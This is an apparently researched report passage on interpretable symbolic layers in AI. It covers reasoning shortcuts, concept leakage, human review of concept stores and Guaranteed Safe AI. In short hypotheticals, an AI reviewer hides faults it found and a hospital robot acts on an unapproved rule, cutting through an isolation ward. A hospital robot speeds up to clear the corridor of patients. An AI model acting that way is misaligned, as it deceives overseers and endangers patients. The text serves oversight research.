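Even a very small system can attach the wrong meanings to its symbols. Marconato and colleagues describe a car whose only rule is to stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian. A neural network sets the concepts `red_light` and `pedestrian` from the camera image, and the car applies the rule to them. Engineers train the network only on whether the car should stop. A network that swaps the two concepts would do as well in this training as a correct one, because either concept makes the car stop.

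The swap starts to matter when engineers reuse the network in an ambulance. In an emergency, the ambulance may pass a red light but must still stop for pedestrians. The table shows what happens in each situation.

| Actual scene | What the swapped network records | Car | What the ambulance should do | What the ambulance does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear road | Neither | Drives on, correctly | Drive on | Drives on |
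| Red light only | `pedestrian` | Stops, correctly | Drive on | Stops |
| Pedestrian only | `red_light` | Stops, correctly | Stop | Drives on |
| Both | Both | Stops, correctly | Stop | Stops |

The car makes no driving mistakes, so tests of its driving would never reveal the problem, but its explanations would be wrong. After stopping for a pedestrian, it would give a red light as the reason. A valid mathematical proof that the car always stops when `pedestrian` is true would not show that it stops for people.

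An earlier paper, *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023), defines a reasoning shortcut as a way of assigning concepts that fits the training answers as well as possible but doesn't match the true concepts. The Pong agent made a different mistake, relying on the wrong symbol even though its symbols were accurate. Shortcuts also occur in practice. Some networks trained on BDD-OIA, a collection of real dashcam images, made accurate driving decisions while confusing pedestrians with red lights.

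### When shortcuts arise

For a small task, people can count the possible shortcuts. Let g be a true combination of concepts, such as a red light and no pedestrian. Let α(g) be the combination that the network reports, and let β be the rule that turns a combination into an action. The network gives the right action throughout training if

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data.

The number of shortcuts is the number of assignments α that meet this condition, minus one for the correct assignment. In the car example, three true combinations mean "stop". The network can report any of these three for each of them, which makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 assignments. Only one combination means "drive on", so it adds no choice, and there are 26 shortcuts. If the car also needs a green light to drive on, seven of the eight combinations mean "stop", and there are 7⁷ − 1 = 823,542 shortcuts.

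Marconato and colleagues identify four things that determine this number, and each suggests remedies.

Whether shortcuts exist depends first on the rule itself, because they need several combinations of concepts that lead to the same answer. A task that required a different action for each of the four combinations of light and pedestrian would have no shortcuts, provided that the training data covered all four. Engineers can sometimes add a rule to separate two concepts, such as a rule that a light is never red and green at once. When a pedestrian walks in front of a green light, the swapped network would record `red_light` and `green_light` together, which the new rule forbids. This isn't always possible. If the task is to add two numbers, for example, engineers can't change the rules of addition.

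The range of training examples matters too. Suppose a network is trained to recognise handwritten digits from only two examples, a 4 and a 5 that add up to 9, and a 3 and a 2 that add up to 5. It could read the 4 as 3, the 5 as 6, the 3 as 1 and the 2 as 4, and still get both sums right. Every shortcut disappears if the training also includes two 5s that add up to 10, and a 5 and a 3 that add up to 8. But more data doesn't always help. The car's 26 shortcuts remain even if its training covers all four situations millions of times.

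Engineers can also change what training rewards. The most direct way is to penalise wrong concepts as well as wrong actions, which requires someone to label the concepts. Another is to train a second network to rebuild the image from the concepts. If the first network labels both 2 and 5 as 4, the rebuilt images will be poor, because the second network gets the same input for both digits. But if the first network consistently swaps two digits, the second can still rebuild the images perfectly.

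Lastly, engineers can restrict what the network can learn, usually by making it process each object separately. When the task is to tell whether two binary digits differ, this cuts the number of shortcuts from 15 to 1. The remaining shortcut is to read every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0. The car would have no shortcuts if the network set `red_light` using only the traffic light and `pedestrian` using only the rest of the road. But other software would have to find the light first, and telling lights from people is part of the problem engineers wanted to solve.

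### How well the remedies work

Labelling the concepts is the most reliable remedy, but it can take a lot of work. In the worst case, annotators would have to label every combination of concepts, because a flexible network can learn the labelled combinations correctly and still get the others wrong. A less laborious version gives the network a few labelled examples of each concept and makes it classify new images by their similarity to these examples. This works if the images of each concept form a distinct group in the network's internal values.

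Training on several tasks at once also helps, but choosing the right tasks can be hard. Suppose the digit network must also judge whether the first digit is greater than the second. This rules out the wrong reading above, which turns the 3 and the 2 into 1 and 4. But the network could read the 3 as 4 and the 2 as 1, keep reading the 4 as 3 and the 5 as 6, and still get both tasks right.

Marconato and colleagues compared ten kinds of remedy for shortcuts from the literature. Several removed all shortcuts in simple digit tasks. Researchers had tested four of the ten on BDD-OIA, and none removed all shortcuts there. This is worrying for use on real roads, because the four included concept labels, the remedy most likely to work.

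If shortcuts remain, engineers can try to find out which concepts they affect. The bears method trains 5 to 10 networks and pushes them towards different concept assignments while keeping their answers accurate. One network might record a pedestrian as `red_light` while another gets it right. Averaging their predictions gives uncertain values for both concepts, but not for green lights, which the networks classify the same way. Annotators can then label the uncertain concepts first. Engineers usually can't identify these concepts from a single network's confidence, because it tends to be high even when the concepts are wrong.

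All of this assumes that people wrote the rules. In most concept bottlenecks, the system also learns how to turn concepts into an answer, so the concepts and the rules can both be wrong and still produce the right answer together. These joint shortcuts can vastly outnumber the shortcuts possible when the rules are fixed. Concept labels can correct the concepts and still leave the rules wrong.

Agents that learn by trial and reward face the same problem. Elena Umili and colleagues studied a game in which the agent must collect a pickaxe and a gem before going to a door, while avoiding lava. Since the agent can collect the two objects in either order, it can swap their names without losing any reward. The swap causes mistakes if the agent is later given a task that needs only the gem.

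Pre-trained vision-language models probably avoid some shortcuts because they have learned to match words with a vast number of images, but they can still misidentify basic visual concepts. Adam Stein and colleagues also found that language models asked to write both the concepts and a program for a task sometimes produce poorly grounded symbols that still lead to accurate answers. A system that has a language model invent its predicates, as several of the robots do, therefore needs a separate check that each predicate means what its name suggests.

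### The difference between 0.51 and 0.57

A concept can be right every time and still carry hidden information. Suppose the hospital robot should stop for people who are walking towards it and drive past people who are standing aside, but its only concept is `person`. Training rewards correct driving. The perception part might learn to give `person` a value of 0.57 for someone approaching, 0.51 for someone standing aside, and nearly 0 when nobody is there. The action part could then compute

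z = 100 × person − 54

and stop the robot if z is above zero. The score is 3 for someone approaching and −3 for someone standing aside, so the robot behaves correctly.

A technician who treats any value above 0.5 as "yes" finds that `person` is always accurate. But the robot is reacting to movement, which no concept describes. If the technician decides that 0.51 is too low and correctly changes it to 1, the score jumps to 46 and the robot stops for someone it should have passed.

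Leakage is the information about the output that remains in the concept values for someone who already knows the true concepts. In the notation of information theory, it is

I(ĉ; y | c),

where ĉ stands for the predicted values, c for the true concepts and y for the correct output. Suppose half the robot's images show a person, and half of those people are approaching. If nobody is there, the right action is certain. If someone is there, knowing `person` leaves one bit of uncertainty about whether to stop, as much as a coin toss. The average over all images is half a bit. The predicted values remove all of this uncertainty, so the leakage is 0.5 bits.

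*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives a medical example. A model recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy using concepts such as tumour grade, which describes how aggressive the cells look. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the concepts covers. During training, the model can learn to encode information about the spread in its value for tumour grade. A doctor who then corrects the grade also erases or changes that hidden information, so the recommendation changes for a reason unrelated to the grade.

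### How researchers discovered leakage

Researchers identified the problem soon after concept bottlenecks became popular in 2020. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) describes how Margeloiu and colleagues (2021) examined which parts of an image influenced each concept. They showed that a network could predict a concept accurately without relying only on the features that belong to it. Mahinpei and colleagues (2021) showed that continuous values, such as probabilities, can let the final part of a model use information about the output or other concepts.

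Havasi and colleagues (2022) traced leakage to lists of concepts that don't fully determine the output, as is usual outside the laboratory. They proposed a hard bottleneck that rounds each concept to 0 or 1 before passing it on. In the hospital, 0.51 and 0.57 would both reach the action part as 1, and the robot would have to treat everyone alike until someone added a concept such as `approaching`.

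*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* explains why ordinary training permits leakage. The training rewards each value for predicting its concept but never penalises it for containing anything else, so a value could in principle encode the entire image and still predict its concept.

### Measuring leakage

The scores that Parisini and colleagues propose compare predicted values with true ones. The main score, which they call concepts-task leakage, is calculated for each concept as

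CTL = max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y)).

H(y), the total uncertainty about the output, is 0.81 bits in the hospital example. The predicted value of `person` removes all of it, while the true value removes 38 per cent, so the score is 0.62. A similar score, called interconcept leakage, measures how much more information the predicted concepts contain about each other than the true ones do.

To show why such scores are necessary, the researchers compared two models of simple coloured shapes that both predicted the concepts and the output perfectly. They then replaced every predicted concept with its true value, which should have made no difference. One model remained perfect, but the other's accuracy fell by 67 percentage points. Their training differed only in the weight λ given to concept accuracy, which was 0.1 for the first model and 0.01 for the second. Koh and colleagues' x-ray models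 had shown a milder version of the same effect.

Across eight datasets, the correlation between the CTL score and the accuracy lost in this way ranged from 0.49 to 0.84, compared with −0.06 to 0.82 for an older measure. The new score is clearly better, but both measures had their weakest correlation on photographs of skin lesions, so it may be least reliable in the medical uses that often motivate this research.

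In the same experiments, leaving out concepts that the task needs increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons. Leakage also increased in 7 of 9 comparisons when the final part of the model was too simple to combine the concepts correctly, because training pushed some of the necessary calculation into the concept values. Giving concept accuracy more weight during training reduced leakage but never eliminated it, and too much weight often made training fail.

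Some newer designs, called concept embedding models, represent each concept with a list of numbers instead of a single value. They are usually more accurate, but the lists can hold much more hidden information. In one bird-classification experiment, their accuracy hardly changed when researchers removed up to 90 per cent of the concepts. This strongly suggests that the named concepts were not the main source of the models' accuracy.

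A low leakage score can itself mislead. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports scores from one training run of each of four designs:

| Design | Leakage about the output (CTL) | Leakage between concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary concept bottleneck | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Probabilistic concept bottleneck | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| Energy-based concept bottleneck | 0.002 | 0.000 |

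The energy-based design has the best scores because it predicts the output from the image rather than from its concepts. Little information leaks into the concepts, but a person who reads them learns little about how the model reached its answer.

Other researchers measure leakage by training separate classifiers. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes training one simple classifier on the true concepts and another on the predicted ones. If the second predicts the output better, the predicted concepts contain extra information. The result can depend on the choice of classifier. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) found this for their own measure in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, which they tested mainly on artificial data where they knew how much information had leaked.

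### Should designers remove leakage or control it?

One fix is to penalise extra information during training. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* proposes the Minimal Concept Bottleneck Model, which sets a target for each concept's internal value, such as 3 if the concept is true and −3 if it is false. Training penalises the squared distance from the target. For the hospital robot, every image of a person would have to produce nearly the same value, whether the person was approaching or not. Training also adds random noise to the values, which hides small differences.

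A different way of learning the concepts may also help. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* reports no sign of leakage in its own design, which models how concepts depend on each other. The same tests showed a drawback of automatic labelling. They found strong leakage in a label-free model, which learns its concepts without hand-labelled examples. That model's final part used information about the answer contained in small differences in the concept values.

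Espinosa Zarlenga argues that removing all leakage is the wrong goal. Concept lists are nearly always incomplete, so a model without leakage will often be too inaccurate to use. The alternative is "benign leakage", in which the extra information stays separate from the part of the model that people change when they correct a concept.

To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a penalty for wrong answers the model gives after all its named concepts are set to their true values. Training then rewards the model for using corrected concepts properly and for keeping other useful information elsewhere. Adding the penalty to a concept embedding model increased its training time by about 10 per cent.

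In one test, models had to identify 200 species of birds from only 22 concepts. A conventional bottleneck with little leakage was right 47.6 per cent of the time. A model with the same 22 concepts, 500 unnamed values and the new penalty was right 73.3 per cent of the time, and its accuracy rose further as the researchers corrected its concepts. Both models predicted the concepts about equally well. For each species, their final parts shared an average of 4.3 of their five most heavily weighted inputs. Without the penalty, they shared only 2.0.

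This is good evidence that leakage needn't stop corrections from working, but it is less reassuring for someone who wants to know what a system is reacting to. Most of the gain in accuracy probably came from the 500 unnamed values, which, like the residual in Steerling-8B, aren't visible to someone reading the 22 concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such information could include misleading patterns in the training data, but regards this as a general problem of neural networks. Accepting that risk in exchange for accuracy seems reasonable for a bird guide, but not for a robot that moves among patients.

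### Tests and their blind spots

No single test covers both failures.

| Test | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Compare concepts with labelled examples | Swapped or merged concepts | Leakage, and errors in situations nobody labelled |
| Count the assignments that fit the rules and data | Whether a task allows shortcuts | Whether a particular model has learned one |
| Train several models and compare their concepts | Concepts that the task doesn't pin down | A wrong meaning that all the models share |
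| Replace predicted concepts with true ones | Leakage, if accuracy falls | Leakage in models trained to handle corrections |
| Compare the information in predicted and true concepts | How much each concept leaks | Information that bypasses the concepts |
| Retrain with shuffled concept labels | Information that reaches the output without help from real labels | Which concept carries it |

Labelled examples give the clearest evidence of a shortcut, but a summary measure calculated from them can miss it. One common measure, concept collapse, detects models that merge several true concepts into one. A network that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 gets a perfect score because it keeps the two digits distinct. A table of true concepts against predicted ones would show the swap.

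Engineers can count possible shortcuts before training a network. A program called countrss estimates the number from the rules and the training data, assuming that the network processes each object separately. Another method checks whether the rules allow only the intended meanings. Both help engineers choose a task, but a network that learns to process objects together may have shortcuts that countrss doesn't count.

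According to Parisini and colleagues, a fall in accuracy when true concepts replace predicted ones is a sure sign of leakage in an ordinary concept bottleneck, but steady accuracy doesn't rule it out. In concept embedding models, the test can even favour the ones that leak more. These models are trained with corrected concepts, so they can learn to store extra information about the answer in the list of numbers that a correction selects.

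In a more drastic test, researchers shuffle the concept labels among the training images, so that each image's labels no longer describe it, and then retrain the model. If the new model still predicts the output well, the information must be getting through without the labels' intended meanings. This tests the design and training method rather than the model already installed in a robot.

Most of these tests need true concept values, and their results apply only to the kinds of situation that the testers included. If everyone in the hospital's test images wears a white coat, a detector of white coats will pass as a detector of people. Photographs of a coat on a hook and a patient in a dressing gown would reveal the error, but someone has to suspect that the detector is responding to coats before they think to include them.

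## How do people inspect and approve the representations, and how well?

People inspect a symbolic layer by reading its entries, tracing single decisions, changing concepts, running tests and checking random samples. They can also require someone's approval before a change takes effect. This is manageable for a few dozen entries. With tens of thousands, people can still read each entry, but they can't check how they all work together. The few experiments with human reviewers suggest that people can often name a concept from its evidence, but that seeing how a model works doesn't make them better at catching its mistakes.

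### From an odd delay to an approved change

Suppose the hospital robot waited outside ward 4 for eleven minutes last night. It has a learned concept, `bed_moving`, and a rule to give way when a moving bed is in its path. An engineer wants to know what went wrong.

She starts by tracing the decision backwards through the log, which shows which rule stopped the robot, which facts satisfied the rule and which camera frame produced each fact. The frame for `bed_moving` shows an empty bed parked in the middle of the corridor, so the rule worked but the fact was wrong. Her trace ends there because the log can't show why the network set `bed_moving` to true.

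She then reads the entry for `bed_moving`, which contains its definition, the rules that use it and some images for which it was true or false. Nearly all the beds in the "true" images are in the middle of a corridor, and nearly all those in the "false" images are against a wall. The concept may represent a bed's position instead of its movement.

To find out, she tests it on four scenes: a moving bed and a parked bed, each in the middle of the corridor and against the wall. She writes down the right answers before running the test so the results can't influence them. The concept is true for both beds in the middle and false for both beds by the wall, which confirms her suspicion.

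She also changes `bed_moving` to false for last night's frame, and the robot's software chooses to drive on, so this fact did cause the delay. Removing the concept would prevent such delays, but when she reruns last month's recorded trips without it, the robot pulls out in front of moving beds. Deleting the opponent worked better in Pong because the agent didn't need it to play well.

She therefore retrains the concept with more images of parked beds and submits the new version for approval. Software reruns the recorded trips with both versions and lists every moment at which the robot would act differently. The software can't show what would have happened next, because the recordings cover only what the robot actually did. A ward manager reads the list and accepts the change, rejects it or sends it back with questions. The old version stays in use until the manager accepts the new one, and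 the log records who decided, so that staff can trace and undo a bad approval.

This review began because someone noticed a delay. To find faults nobody has noticed, the hospital can have software pick random entries each month for the engineer to read and test.

A reviewer can trace a word in Steerling-8B's output to the concepts that contributed most to the word's score. The system can also search an index of about 11 billion training passages for ones that resemble the output. Madsen and colleagues tested the index by searching for 1,000 passages it already contained, and the passage appeared in the top ten results 96.8 per cent of the time. The index is therefore good at finding similar text, but that text did not necessarily cause the output.

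Reviewers also have to recognise a fault when they see it. *Knowledge maintenance* (Menzies, 1999) reviews methods for maintaining expert systems. It criticises many of them for assuming that errors become obvious once people write knowledge at a high enough level, and that people can understand a program by watching it run. The engineer could watch the robot give way to beds for weeks without learning that it reacts to the beds' position.

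### How long it takes to read 33,732 concepts

One person spending two minutes on each of Steerling's 33,732 labelled concepts could read them all in 1,124 hours, or 28 working weeks, a modest expense for a company that trains large models. But two minutes is probably too short for important entries. In the household-robot project described earlier, experts approved 92 safety rules in two days, or about ten minutes per rule even if only one expert was working at a time. At that rate, one person would need almost three years to review all the concepts.

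Reading entries one at a time also misses faults that arise from combinations of entries. Steerling's entries form 569 million pairs (n(n − 1)/2 for n entries) and 6.4 trillion groups of three. A reviewer who spent ten seconds on each pair would need about 790 working years.

Limiting how many others each entry can affect can greatly reduce this number. If each entry could affect only 20 others, there would be about 337,000 pairs to check, which a team of six could finish in just under a year at two minutes per pair. This is one reason to divide a symbolic layer into modules with few connections between them, as Ruthenis and the 2023 framework propose.

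Reviewers can estimate the number of faulty entries from a random sample. If a fraction p of the entries is wrong, the chance of finding no errors among n randomly chosen entries is about

(1 − p)^n

If 1 per cent of entries are wrong, the chance of finding no errors in a random sample of 300 is 4.9 per cent. So if a reviewer reads such a sample and finds nothing wrong, we can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below 1 per cent. The table shows what we can conclude from finding no errors in samples of different sizes.

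| Entries read, all correct | Time at two minutes each | Error rate could still be | Wrong entries in the full list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 hour | 9.5% | about 3,200 |
| 300 | 10 hours | 1% | about 335 |
| 3,000 | 100 hours | 0.1% | about 34 |

These figures hold only if the reviewer recognises every error in the sample, and they don't account for some errors being more serious than others. If the list had a single dangerous entry, a sample of 300 would include it less than 1 per cent of the time.

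Reviewers should therefore read the riskiest entries in full and sample the rest. Steerling has about 126 labels for tone, demographic groups and alignment-related topics, and one person could read them all in about four hours. But someone has to decide which entries are risky, and a misleading name could lead them to misclassify an entry.

### Can people recognise the concepts?

Guide Labs tested whether people could make sense of the concepts in its vocabulary. A language model had named the concepts, and language models can give a convincing name to passages that have nothing meaningful in common. Madsen and colleagues therefore showed people the evidence for each concept without its name.

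The evidence was a list of words that occur unusually often in passages with that concept. The researchers ranked the words by

lift(w, c) = P(w | c) / P(w),

where P(w | c) is how often word w occurs in passages with concept c, and P(w) is how often it occurs in all passages. For example, if "ward" is 40 times as common in passages about hospital planning as in text generally, its lift is 40. The researchers left out very rare words, which could score highly by chance.

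In the first phase, nine people looked at word lists for 100 concepts, ten from each of the nine largest subject areas and ten from the rest. They wrote a name for each list and rated from 1 to 5 whether the words formed a recognisable concept. This is harder than approving a supplied name. The average rating was 3.52, with 55 per cent of responses at 4 or 5 (a recognisable concept) and 17 per cent at 1 or 2 (incoherent or noisy words). The raters agreed only moderately. For 53 per cent of the concepts, they were unanimous about whether the words were coherent.

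The second phase covered 34 concepts. Eight people rated how well several possible names fitted each word list, without knowing where the names came from. Nobody rated a name they had written. The names included the language model's, those that people had written in the first phase, and two wrong ones taken from related concepts.

| Source of the name | Average fit (1–5) |
|---|---|
| Language model | 3.98 |
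| People in the first phase | 3.50 |
| Different concept with a similar name | 2.72 |
| Different concept from a nearby subject | 2.08 |

When the researchers compared a language model's name with a person's name for the same list, the model's name did better 62 per cent of the time. Its advantage was larger for lists that people had found coherent in the first phase. This suggests that the model was describing real patterns, because a model that merely wrote plausible phrases would be unlikely to do better on the coherent lists.

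This is good evidence that the names generally make sense, but it doesn't show that a reviewer could find the bad ones. People gave wrong names with similar wording an average rating of 2.72, not far below the 3.50 for human-written names. They also saw right and wrong names together, whereas a reviewer reading the vocabulary sees one name per concept, with nothing to compare it to.

The words also came from the passages used to train Steerling, not from the trained model. The study therefore tests the vocabulary, and a concept with a sensible name could still do something else inside the model. Madsen and colleagues say their study doesn't validate every concept and that users may need further checks for particular subjects or concepts. Some concepts require specialist knowledge that the participants may have lacked.

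### Seeing how a model works and missing its mistakes

A reviewer may understand every part of a model and still fail to notice when it is wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, in four experiments with a total of 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple model, which multiplied features such as floor area by fixed amounts and added the results.

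The first experiment randomly divided 1,250 people into five groups. One group had no model. The other four saw the same predictions for the same apartments, but the model used either two features or eight, and people either saw the amount it added for each feature or saw only its prediction. After ten practice apartments, each person estimated the prices of twelve more. For each apartment, people with a model first guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate.

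The last two apartments were unusual. One had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its prediction was much too high. People who could see the model's workings had all the information they needed to spot the error.

People who saw the model's workings did worse than those who saw only its prediction, staying closer to the bad prediction. The other unusual apartment was a real one with one bedroom and two bathrooms. People with a model made larger errors on it than people without one, and those who saw the workings made larger errors than those who didn't.

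People who saw the workings of the two-feature version guessed the model's predictions more accurately than any other group. But on ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-feature version. Participants could have done better by following the model more closely, because it was more accurate than they were on these apartments. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices closer to those in the rest of the United States, gave very similar results.

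Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that the extra numbers in the model's workings distracted people from an apartment's strange combination of rooms, and the later experiments suggest this too. In the third, people estimated every price before they learned about the model, and those who then saw its workings corrected its mistakes better than in the first two experiments. In the fourth, the disadvantage of seeing the workings almost disappeared among people who saw a note pointing out that an apartment was unusual. In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight features and their amounts were also the worst at guessing the model's predictions and made the largest errors in price.

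These participants were members of the public paid a small fixed amount, so trained engineers might do better. The model was also far simpler than a robot's symbolic layer, which probably makes the result more worrying, since a larger layer gives reviewers more to look at. Based on these experiments, the hospital's review software could ask the engineer what she sees in the camera image before showing her the robot's concepts. It could also highlight unusual combinations, such as a bed that is "moving" with nobody near it.

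### When a correction makes things worse

Experiments on concept bottlenecks, including those with x-rays and game-playing agents, usually replace wrong concept values with known correct ones. They rarely measure how often a person would choose the correct value, and a real reviewer will be less accurate.

A reviewer can fix most of a system's errors and still make it less accurate by changing values that were correct. Suppose the robot's perception part sets 1,000 concept values and gets 40 wrong. A reviewer checks all of them, fixes 32 of the errors and mistakenly changes 5 per cent of the 960 correct values. That leaves 8 original errors and adds 48 new ones, so the total rises from 40 to 56.

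The result improves if the reviewer checks only where errors are common. Suppose software picks out the 110 least certain values, which include 30 of the errors. With the same skill, the reviewer fixes 24 errors and introduces 4, so the total falls to 20. But this method would miss many reasoning shortcuts, because networks are often confident about concepts they have learned wrongly.

A hospital could test its reviewers on images for which it already knows the right answers, then let them change only the concepts they judge more accurately than the robot does. The test would also show which concepts people find hardest to judge from a single camera frame, likely including movement.

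### XCON's growing rulebook

The longest practical experience of reviewing a large set of working rules comes from expert systems. Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer manufacturer, used a program called XCON to check customers' orders and work out how to assemble each computer. Customers chose from many parts, and some orders included incompatible parts or left out essential ones.

John McDermott and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University built the program, originally called R1, and delivered it to Digital in 1980 with about 750 rules. *R1 and Beyond* (Polit, 1984), an account from inside the company, reported 2,500 rules. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, 1987) reported 6,200, about half of which changed every year. *Configuring the Computer System*, a University of Auckland course text, gives a count of 10,129 by September 1988.

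Many of these changes were unavoidable because Digital kept introducing new products. Wright (1993) cites the company's estimate that 40 to 50 per cent of XCON's product knowledge changed each year, and says that this rate, combined with the number of rules, made maintenance expensive. Some changes would have been necessary even if the products had stayed the same. Menzies describes another expert system whose developers always found one more important addition to make.

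The course text translates into English one of XCON's rules, which has 14 conditions and five actions and decides whether a particular disk drive can go in a cabinet. One condition is that no disk on a certain internal connection is still waiting for a place, so the rule can't run until other rules have dealt with those disks. Someone who understands every word of the rule therefore still has to find out which other rules must run first.

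XCON had 6,200 rules, and Digital changed about 3,100 a year, or 12 each working day. At half an hour per change, one person could have reviewed them all in 1,550 hours a year, less than a full-time job. But those changes could have affected how the rules in about 14 million pairs interacted. Soloway reported that XCON still performed satisfactorily but was becoming harder to change. These interactions were probably a large part of the reason.

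Maintaining the rules also required skills that Digital didn't have at first. Polit reports that the company gave the job to a team made up mostly of engineers with no expertise in AI, who needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon to take over. Digital later trained maintainers with a 14-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. Digital also developed a new rule language, RIME, to make XCON's successor easier to maintain.

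The company considered the effort worthwhile. According to the course text, XCON cost many millions of dollars and saved about 40 million dollars a year by preventing mistakes. People can therefore keep thousands of changing rules usable if preventing errors saves enough money to pay for trained staff. But a wrong order could usually be fixed with another cable or cabinet, so XCON didn't have to be free of serious errors. XCON also used rules that people had written deliberately, whereas reviewers of a learned system may first have to work out what each entry means.

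### Using AI to help with the review

Language models can read far more entries than people can. Guide Labs used a language model to rate how well concepts fitted passages of text, and it produced 12.2 million ratings across 2.93 million passages. At ten seconds per rating, a person would need about 17 working years to do the same. People rated the concepts for only 50 of the passages.

An AI reviewer could also decide which entries people should read. Suppose 1 per cent of Steerling's labelled concepts, or 337, have the wrong name. A language model reviews every entry, flags 303 of the wrong ones and mistakenly flags 5 per cent of the correct ones. People then have 1,973 entries to read, which takes 66 hours instead of 1,124, but they don't see the other 34 wrong entries. To confirm that errors are this rare among the unflagged entries, people would have to read about 3,000 of them and find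 nothing wrong, which would take another 100 hours. The total of 166 hours is about one-seventh of the time needed to read everything.

These savings depend on how often the AI reviewer misses errors, which is hard to judge if the reviewer resembles the system under review. In Guide Labs' pipeline, the Mistral model that tagged the passages and named the concepts also rated the results. Madsen and colleagues chose it because it was the smallest model they tried that reliably followed the required format, and they cared more about this than about its general ability. If the model misunderstands a medical term, it could attach the wrong tag, write a name that fits the tag and then rate the name highly.

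If two reviewers each miss 10 per cent of errors independently, only 1 per cent get past both, but if they miss the same errors, the second review adds nothing. Two models from different companies may still share mistakes because they learned from much of the same text. Guide Labs' human study provides a partly independent check, since people preferred the Mistral model's names without knowing where they came from. But the study compared names with each other and didn't test whether the model's millions of ratings agreed with people's.

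People don't need to trust an AI reviewer as much when it reports a specific fault that they can check. Menzies describes an early example, QMOD/HT4, which tested scientific theories against data. A theory consisted of links such as "when x rises, y falls". The program searched for chains of links that led from the known causes to the observed effects. It then grouped the chains into consistent explanations, in which nothing had to rise and fall at the same time. If even the best explanation left some observations unexplained, the theory was wrong or incomplete.

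QMOD/HT4 found unnoticed errors in peer-reviewed theories about how nerves and glands interact, using the same data that had been published to support those theories. A scientist could confirm an error without trusting the program by checking the observation that the theory failed to explain. Similarly, an AI reviewer that flags `bed_moving` as possibly faulty could show the engineer an image of a parked bed for which the concept evaluates to true.

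A report that nothing is wrong is much harder to check than a report of a fault. An AI reviewer might report no faults because there are none, because it searched in the wrong places, or because it did not report the ones it found. The last possibility matters most when people want to know whether an advanced AI system is deceiving them. If the reviewer is a similar system, it may be deceptive too.

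Menzies calls a related difficulty the "recursive maintenance problem". People who use one body of knowledge to maintain another must also maintain the first, which may require a third. A hospital that uses a language model to review its robot must also check the language model, and recheck it whenever the supplier updates it.

People can limit this regress by testing the reviewer on known errors. The engineer could give 100 concepts the wrong names in a copy of the robot's concept store and count how many the language model flags. If it flags 90, she can estimate that it misses about 10% of such errors. But the errors she invents may be easier to spot than the ones that training produces. She might call a concept for wheelchairs `fire_door`, but she wouldn't think to plant a concept called `bed_moving` that responds to the bed's position.

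## What do safety and capability require of such a system?

A symbolic layer makes a system safe only if four conditions hold: the layer contains everything the action part relies on, the perception part fills it in correctly, people approve changes before the system uses them, and the action part pursues acceptable goals. A capable system also needs concepts that people lack, skills that nobody can write down, quick reactions and constant learning. These needs conflict with the safety conditions, so designers have to decide which of those conditions to weaken.

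### Four ways the hospital robot can fail

Each condition can fail while the other three hold. Suppose the hospital has deleted `wears_uniform` so that the robot can't favour staff, but the action part also receives the camera image through a residual connection. Every entry in the layer is correct and approved, and the robot's goal is to deliver medicines without hurting anyone. The robot still gives way to people in blue, because in training they were usually in a hurry. Staff can't find this reason by reading the layer.

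Without a residual, the robot can still fail through perception, for example by missing a crouching patient.

An unapproved entry can cause harm even if it is true. For example, the robot might discover that the door to ward 6 opens when pushed, add `passable(door6)` to its concept store and start using the ward as a short cut. The store doesn't record that ward 6 isolates infectious patients, but a ward manager would know this and reject the change.

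Finally, suppose the layer is complete, accurate and approved, and it includes the prediction that patients step aside when the robot approaches quickly. A robot that aims to protect patients will slow down, while one that aims only for fast deliveries will speed up to clear the corridor. Both use the same world-model, so the hospital couldn't tell them apart by inspecting it. Improving the model would make the second robot better at getting patients to move aside.

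Engineers could write the goal into a search program, as Ruthenis suggests, but they would still have to express it correctly. They could instead leave the robot's goals unchanged and check its actions.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose to check an AI system's actions mathematically. They compare current AI testing to early bridge-building: about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, before engineers had a good theory of why bridges stand. Their design has three components:

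- The world-model describes how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain.
- The safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. Ideally, society would choose the acceptable level of risk through public deliberation.
- The verifier produces a proof, or a limit on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification according to the world-model.

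The AI that proposes actions can remain completely opaque. If every route the verifier approves is safe, the hospital doesn't need to know why the robot selects a particular one. For any harm the specification covers, the approach therefore doesn't have to meet two of the four conditions, those on hidden information and goals. But people have to be able to trust the world-model and the specification.

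Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each component by how much safety each option would provide if it worked. The table shows three levels for each component.

| Component | Low | Middle | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| World-model (0–5) | 1: a trained simulator that nobody can read | 3: causal models that experts have fully audited | 5: no model, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
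| Specification (0–7) | 2: ordinary language, interpreted by an opaque AI | 4: logic in which neural networks supply the meaning of some terms | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier (0–10) | 1: improvised tests | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran forever | 10: a proof short enough for people to read and check |

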